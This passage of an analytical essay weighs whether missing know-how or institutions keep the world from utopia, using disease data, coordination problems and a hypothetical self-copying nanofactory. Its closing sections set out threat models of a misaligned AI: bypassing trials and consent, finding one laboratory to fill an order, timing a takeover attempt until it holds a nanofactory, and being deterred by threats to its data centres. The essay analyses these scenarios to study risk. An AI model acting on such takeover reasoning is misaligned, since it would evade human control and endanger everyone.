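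Measles gives even clearer evidence, because its main remedy, a vaccine, has been licensed since 1963. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) estimates that 72,000 people died of measles in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2000. That implies about 800,000 deaths in 2000, when the vaccine was already 37 years old. The improvement since then has come mostly from vaccinating more children, so by the second test, delivery was the binding constraint.

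Xinhua's *Why is measles making a global comeback?* (2026) reports that 84% of children received a first dose of measles vaccine in 2025 and 77% received the recommended second dose, while preventing outbreaks takes 95%. The threshold is high because measles is so contagious. In a population with no immunity, one infected person would pass it to about 15 others. If a share p of people are immune, that number falls to 15 × (1 − p). Outbreaks die out when it is below one, which requires p to be more than about 93%. The target is a little higher because the vaccine doesn't work for everyone. With 77% immune, each case would still lead to three or four more.

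Even the United States, a rich country, lost its measles elimination status in November 2026. By late that month it had recorded 6,039 cases for the year, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026), and annual cases were at a 35-year high. Xinhua mentions religious and personal objections to vaccination and declining trust in health institutions. A vaccine that needed no refrigeration or injections would probably reach more children in remote villages, but it wouldn't persuade parents who object to vaccination or distrust health institutions.

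Missing know-how is only part of why malaria persists. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) reports an estimated 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before. The World Health Organization (WHO) blames shrinking donor funding, inadequate coverage, climate change and biological resistance. Better know-how would help most against resistance, because mosquitoes and parasites evolve and old remedies stop working. But existing remedies could save many more people. Reported malaria deaths in Burkina Faso fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, and allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) quotes a charity director who credits the combined efforts of everyone working on malaria control. One year's figures can change for other reasons, such as rainfall, so this evidence is only suggestive.

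A lack of money can also cause a lack of know-how. allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026) describes the vaccine RTS,S as a turning point in the fight against malaria. Researchers created it in 1987, but WHO didn't recommend it for wide use until 2021. The science was hard, but companies also had little reason to hurry, because malaria mostly kills people who can't pay much for a vaccine.

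### Harms that nobody can yet prevent

Money has not kept anyone from growing old. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at the age of 122, and nobody since is known to have lived longer. If people lacked only better institutions or wider access to existing treatments, at least a few billionaires in well-run countries should have beaten her record by a wide margin.

Dementia is similar. WHO estimates that 57 million people had it in 2021, and the drugs for Alzheimer's disease, its most common cause, at best slow the decline. WHO also estimates that dementia cost the world $1.3 trillion in 2019, about half of which was care by relatives and friends. Families and governments therefore already put a lot of money and time into coping without a cure, which is what we would expect to see on the first and third tests if a cure were what's missing. Know-how isn't the only limit, though. In 2024 a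 *Lancet* commission estimated that dealing with 14 risk factors, including high blood pressure and hearing loss, could prevent or delay up to 45% of cases.

If someone found a cure, delivery would become the next limit. If the cure reached the same share of patients as the share of children who get a first dose of measles vaccine, it would still help about 48 million of the 57 million.

The claim that missing know-how keeps today's world from being a utopia is strongest for disease and ageing, if we measure harm in deaths. WHO attributes at least 43 million deaths in 2021 to noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. About 25 million of those who died were 70 or older, and many had received the best care available. The other 18 million died younger, mostly outside rich countries, so better access to existing treatment could have saved many of them. Counting deaths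 alone gives old age too much weight, because a child who dies of measles loses many more years of life. Even so, ageing is an enormous harm that existing knowledge can't remove. But the missing know-how is medical, and nanotechnology is only one way that might provide it.

### Failures of cooperation

Rich, well-run countries are a misleading guide to whether missing know-how is what sustains wars and arms races. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024, or more than $300 for every person alive. Rich countries are still in arms races because they aren't confident that their rivals would stop building missiles if they did, even though they know how to stop.

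In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander argues that when people compete, someone can often get ahead by sacrificing something that everyone values. The others then have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Everyone can end up worse off, even though nobody wanted that result and everyone understood what was happening.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter that stops a farm's pollution costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, they all earn $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300, and the extra waste costs each farm, including his own, only $1. Every farmer has the same reason to switch off the filter, so profits eventually fall to zero.

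These farmers already know how to clean the lake. A better filter wouldn't necessarily save them, as the table shows for several prices.

| Monthly cost of a filter | Profit per farm if all use filters | Profit for the first farm to stop | Profit per farm in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $700 | $999 | $0 |
| $150 | $850 | $999 | $0 |
| $10 | $990 | $999 | $0 |
| $0.50 | $999.50 | $999 | $999.50 |

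Cutting the cost of a filter from $300 to $10 doesn't change the result. Once it costs less than $1, each farmer has a selfish reason to use one and the problem disappears. So know-how can solve a cooperation problem, but it may have to improve a great deal before it has any effect.

Arms races are harder to solve this way because each side cares about how its weapons compare with the other's. If missiles cost half as much, two rivals can each buy twice as many for the same money. If both do, neither is safer, but neither can stop at the old number unless the other does too.

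New know-how can even make things worse. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. Nielsen worries that someone will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of no such recipe today, so ignorance still gives some protection. Hausmann and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in economics, where lifting a limit on foreign borrowing normally helps a country but can do harm if households already save too little.

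Alexander's examples can make cooperation look more hopeless than it is. The fish farmers could sign a contract with a fine of more than $299 a month for switching off a filter, if someone could check the filters and collect the fines. Know-how can help with the checking. The United States and the Soviet Union relied partly on spy satellites to verify their 1972 agreement to limit nuclear missiles. Alexander hopes for a superintelligence with human values that could permanently end destructive competition. It would need to know how to achieve cooperation and also have the power to enforce it.

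### When cheaper technology gets around politics

Fukuyama's critics can point to mobile phones as a technology that got around a political obstacle. In 2000 sub-Saharan Africa had about one landline for every 100 people. State telephone monopolies had little reason to improve and often left customers waiting years for a connection. A landline network also needs a cable to every home, which means digging up streets and guarding the copper against thieves. A mobile company can serve thousands of customers from one tower with its own generator, and because customers pay in advance, it doesn't need courts to collect bills. Africans now have more than 80 mobile subscriptions per 100 people. Hausmann notes that even Somalia, which had no working central government for years, has mobile phone service.

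This could happen without the monopolies becoming efficient, because people could do without them. But politics still mattered. Ethiopia's government allowed only its own company to offer mobile service until 2022, and for years Ethiopians had fewer phones than their neighbours in Kenya.

Cheap technology could bypass the politics of water in the same way. If a household device made any water safe for almost nothing, nobody would have to dig up a street, lay off a union member or raise a tax, and the gangs would lose most of their customers. But chlorine already comes close to this. A small, inexpensive dose kills most of the dangerous germs in a family's drinking water, yet many families who could get it don't use it. Using it takes some effort every day, it changes the taste, and nobody can see the illnesses it prevents.

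The American measles outbreak is a similar failure, since most parents there can get their children vaccinated free or through insurance. A mobile phone is useful to its owner even if most of the neighbours refuse to buy one. A vaccinated child is also much safer than an unvaccinated one, but nearly every family in town has to vaccinate to stop an outbreak.

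## What nanotechnology would change under different goals and institutions

Suppose a complete, working design for a nanofactory arrives tomorrow. It includes instructions for building the first one with equipment laboratories already own, and all the practical tricks a technician would normally learn on the job. The finished desktop machine performs as Drexler calculated and can copy itself in under three hours. Whoever has the design knows everything about building nanofactories, but people's money, laws and motives have not changed.

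The effects of nanotechnology would depend on who has the design. Someone might publish it to the whole world, one state or company might keep it to itself, or a superintelligence might use it for its own goals.

### If everyone has the design

If the number of factories doubled every 10,000 seconds, 33 doublings would turn one factory into 8.6 billion, more than one for every person alive, in less than four days. Delivering the machines, electricity and raw materials would take longer, so manufacturing would no longer be the slow step.

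This is close to the future Drexler (2013) hopes for in *Radical Abundance*, where solar panels cost no more than cardboard. In a lecture reported by the University of Groningen (2013), he promised very cheap production with hardly any pollution and no need for rare materials. He added that the technology could fix global warming, and admitted that the list might sound ridiculous. A description from the Oxford Martin School mentions rolls of tough solar film for resurfacing roads and roofs, and calls the world's material development ultimately a manufacturing problem.

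The energy part of this is plausible if the factories work, but energy would become one of the main costs. At 25% efficiency, someone who made 10 kg of carbon goods a day from carbon dioxide would use about 15 kilowatts around the clock, well above the average American's total energy use today. Supplying that from solar film would take about 300 square metres, more than a tennis court, assuming average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre and film that captures a quarter of it. Someone in a tower block wouldn't have that much space, though a farmer would.

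Open Philanthropy expects that atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's current name for the technology, would also greatly improve medicine. A nanofactory could make better laboratory instruments, and perhaps litres of Freitas's artificial blood cells. But with a design for the factory, researchers would still have to work out what would cure a disease such as dementia, and then test it in people.

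### How quickly people would use it

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting slow change. Most of its reasoning about AI also applies to nanofactories. It distinguishes between inventing a new method, building products with it, and adoption, when a person or firm decides to use a product. A nanofactory design that arrived tomorrow would complete only the invention.

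Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Caution adds further delay where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for warning hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to test new products slowly.

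Even people who build AI have found adoption slower than they expected. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in August 2026 that he had underestimated the economy's inertia (TechSpot, *We've all been too ambitious*, 2026). About 49% of American adults were using chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Lambert thinks society resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions, and that the AI revolution could take a century (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*, 2026).

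The strongest reply comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to transform the world soon. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for spotting sepsis. The AI Futures Project also expects the first important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, which face less regulation than hospitals or can change the rules. It concedes that factories and robots would be harder.

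Both sides have a point about the nanofactory, because some of its products would come into use much faster than others. People could use a cheap shirt or phone without changing how they live, so they would start at once, and a desktop machine could spread from neighbour to neighbour as ChatGPT spread among doctors. A new drug would still need trials, and a solar road would need a council's approval and a road closure while workers laid it. I would expect the cheap goods to arrive in months and much of the medicine to take years.

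The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by people from both camps and published in Asterisk, says that AI able to do virtually everything as well as top humans would not be a normal technology if people deployed it within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build such AI quickly, since they think it would have to learn from slow experience in the real world. In a 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. So *AI as Normal Technology* is good evidence about how people adopt useful things, but much weaker evidence about a world that already contains a superintelligence.

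### What would stay scarce

Free manufacturing would lower some prices much more than others. Suppose land accounts for half the price of a city flat, and labour and materials for a quarter each. Free materials would cut the price by a quarter, and robot builders by another quarter. But buyers who spent less on everything else could bid more for the land, so the final price might hardly fall.

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. If 100 families want the ten houses beside a lake, making every family ten times as rich still leaves 90 of them without one. Status is also a positional good, and according to Shortform's summary of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it stays scarce however advanced a society's technology is. Attention is limited too, because an hour of someone's undivided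 attention takes an hour of that person's time. On average, people can't receive more attention from one another than they give. An AI companion might be a good substitute for some people, but not for someone who wants the attention of a particular friend.

Abundance would still be valuable. The Independent describes a mythical land of plenty from nearly 500 years ago, where the walls were made of sausages and cheese rained from the sky. By a medieval peasant's standards, people with a full refrigerator and a food delivery app already live in such a land. They still compete over houses and status, but they are much better off than hungry people who compete over the same things.

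In *Deep Utopia* (2024), which Shortform summarises, Bostrom asks what people would want if technology solved every practical problem. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality" because nobody's effort would be needed for any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with the shallow utopias of earlier writers, where sickness and scarcity remain but society handles them better. In Bostrom's version, people could also redesign their own minds to remove boredom, though it isn't obvious that this would make their lives good.

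Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists some of the purposes that Bostrom considers for people, such as making the universe more interesting or keeping up their ancestors' traditions. A friend could also give someone a purpose by asking for something that only that person can do. A machine can't replace that particular person, which is also why attention stays scarce. So some of the scarcity that technology can't remove might give people something to do. Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom leaves humans in charge, with much the same desires as before, which it considers a fantasy.

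*Deep Utopia* gives the utopia claim less support than its subject suggests, because Bostrom starts by supposing that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. Hammerton's (2024) review likewise describes the starting point as success with moral and political challenges as well as technological ones. A nanofactory design would provide only some of the technology. However, utopia in the modest sense of a world without large avoidable harms doesn't require settling the meaning of life, so Bostrom's puzzle about meaning is no reason to think such a world is out of reach.

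### Weapons from a desktop factory

A nanofactory that can make almost anything can also make weapons. Open Philanthropy warns that atomically precise manufacturing would probably make new weapons much easier to develop, and quick and cheap to mass-produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention drone swarms among the destructive technologies that rapid progress might bring. Drones would be easier for a nanofactory to make than replicators that have to survive in open air.

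If everyone has the design, safety depends on the most dangerous owner. Suppose a million people own unrestricted factories, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of using one to cause a global catastrophe. The chance that somebody does so within a year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

With 10,000 owners it would be about 1%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a risk that seems negligible for each person can be intolerable for a whole population.

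Manufacturers could build factories that make only approved products, but the published design would let a determined person build one without that restriction. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a similar argument about bans that Bostrom made in 2002. Bostrom wrote that regulation can be effective even if a few people break it, but that with destructive nanobots that copy themselves in nature, "even a single breach could be terminal". Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of bans, since house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

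Nielsen's reply works well for harms that people can recover from. If locks prevented nine out of ten attacks with ordinary drones, they would save many lives. They would do less against a catastrophe that only has to happen once. In the example with a million owners, cutting each person's risk by 90% lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe from 63% to about 10%, but the chance over 20 years is still 86%. Locks would mostly give people more time to develop better defences. Bostrom wanted those defences in place before many independent powers had the offensive technology, and publishing the design would make that order impossible.

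### If one state or company has it

A single owner of nanotechnology could sell sealed factories that make only safe products, and could build defences before anyone else had the means to attack, but it would also decide what everyone else was allowed to make.

How much power this gives the owner depends on the doubling time. If two rivals start with the same amount of equipment and both double it every T years, but one starts L years earlier, the earlier one has 2^(L/T) times as much as the other. The table shows this ratio for some of the doubling times for ordinary factories, solar power and nanotechnology.

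| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (2017 factory methods) | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 weeks (Autofac) | 1.8 times | 37 times |
| 16 days (Binder's solar system) | 3.7 times | 2,700 times |
| Under 3 hours (Drexler's nanofactory) | as much as energy and materials allow | as much as energy and materials allow |

A month's lead matters little with ordinary factories, but a leader with nanofactories could fill all the land it controlled with machines and use all its available energy before a rival a month behind had made its first machine. A rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to steal the design or attack before the nanofactory was ready, so the most dangerous time might be just before anyone had a working one.

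Some technological monopolies last. Nielsen cites ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced computer chips. Since 2018, the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. A nanofactory design that included all the practical know-how would be easier to steal than ASML's technology, because a thief would need only the file.

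The owner would also still depend on its staff. People would have to design the products, guard the building and operate the weapons, and any of them could leak the file or refuse an order. AI that did their jobs would remove this check. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat a takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a danger separate from misaligned AI. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes a similar worry that the first country to get self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

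### Who has to ask permission

A superintelligence that has the design and respects people's consent must wait for trials, permits and agreement like anyone else. A misaligned one can go ahead without them unless someone can force it to wait.

Suppose a project needs ten years of research, one year of construction and nine years of trials, permits and negotiation, one after another. An AI that does the research instantly but still goes through the trials, permits and negotiation finishes in ten years instead of 20. A misaligned AI that skips those steps finishes in one year instead of 11. The same know-how therefore makes the good project twice as fast and the harmful one 11 times as fast. More know-how wouldn't speed up the good project any further, because the trials, permits and negotiation are now the main limit.

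Fukuyama's point about city politics may therefore hold for the good that a superintelligence could do next year, but not for the harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, accepts a version of this for people who misuse AI, because an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their earlier essay notes that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, which met a powerful public backlash in many places.

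The number of people who have to agree also matters. Suppose a beneficial project needs approval from five separate bodies, and each has an independent 70% chance of saying yes. The chance that all five approve is 17%. A misaligned AI that wants a laboratory to fill a strange order needs only one to agree. If each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of agreeing, asking 100 of them gives a 99% chance that at least one will.

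That last figure falls sharply if the laboratories share a good screening system, because they would then all refuse the same order. Kapoor and Narayanan favour defences of this kind. They point out that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act now to make the first two harder to obtain. In the nanofactory case, the design itself supplies the skill, and the first working factory could make much of the equipment. Screening would therefore have to stop the attacker before that factory was finished.

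The asymmetry has limits. People can agree quickly when they want to. The first Covid-19 vaccines went from a published genetic sequence to authorisation in less than a year, partly because companies ran stages of the work at the same time. A misaligned AI would also have to test its machines to find out whether they worked, even if it ignored regulators. But it could test a weapon less than companies test a medicine, which has to help patients without harming them.

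A misaligned AI that still needs human labour and trade is also constrained by people, and in public it might wait for the same permits as a well-behaved AI. But this constraint is weaker than having to get people's consent, because it applies only to actions that people can detect and would punish. Also, only the people whose help the AI needs have a say, not everyone it might harm.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to make this dependence last. They expect AIs that pursue their own plans to be misaligned by default, which would put them in strategic competition with people and could lead to catastrophic violence. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides gain more from trade than from fighting. Trade can benefit even a party that does everything better than its partner. But for peace to last, the AI has to gain more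 from trading with people than it would from taking their land and energy. A nanofactory would make human goods less valuable to the AI and conquest easier, so the proposal is much more promising before the AI has one.

### Whether rivals would keep one another in check

If only one actor knows how to build nanotechnology and no longer needs anyone else, that actor's goals largely decide what happens. If everyone has the design, the result may depend less on what most people want than on what the most reckless owner wants and whether the others can stop that person. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the outcome also depends on more than aligning AI. People with perfectly obedient AIs could still seize power, fight over resources in space or treat digital minds badly.

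The main objection to the view is that many powerful actors would restrain one another. Suppose people with loyal AIs hold 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI holds 1%. If they can copy any plan that works for the misaligned AI, they should keep about 99% of their influence. This argument assumes that their AIs are about as capable as the misaligned one and that attacking is no easier than defending. If stopping each attacking drone takes one defensive drone, the side with 1% loses, but if it takes 200, that side can break through.

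Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives other reasons why good AIs might fail to stop bad ones. For instance, people might not trust the good AIs enough to let them act. This is the problem of permission again, since a loyal AI that spotted a hostile nanofactory would have to persuade a government to act while the factory was doubling every few hours. Nielsen adds that making one AI safe doesn't make a rival's AI safe.

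*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* suggests that the first misaligned AIs to try to seize power might be no stronger than the people and AIs opposing them. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might try despite a small chance of success, because waiting would mean certain defeat. People would then have a good chance of stopping it, and would learn that the danger was real. But an AI with a nanofactory design would have a reason to wait, if it could, until the factory was finished.

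*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity will get the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives, and that building such a world requires enough stability among competing powers. Nuclear weapons might provide some of that stability, because a country with a month's lead in nanofactories could still lose its cities in a nuclear strike. But that stability might not last, because a nanofactory could make millions of missile interceptors. Nielsen notes that critics of Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield feared a country protected from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. A misaligned AI would have no cities to lose, but threats to its data centres might deter it until it could make its own chips.
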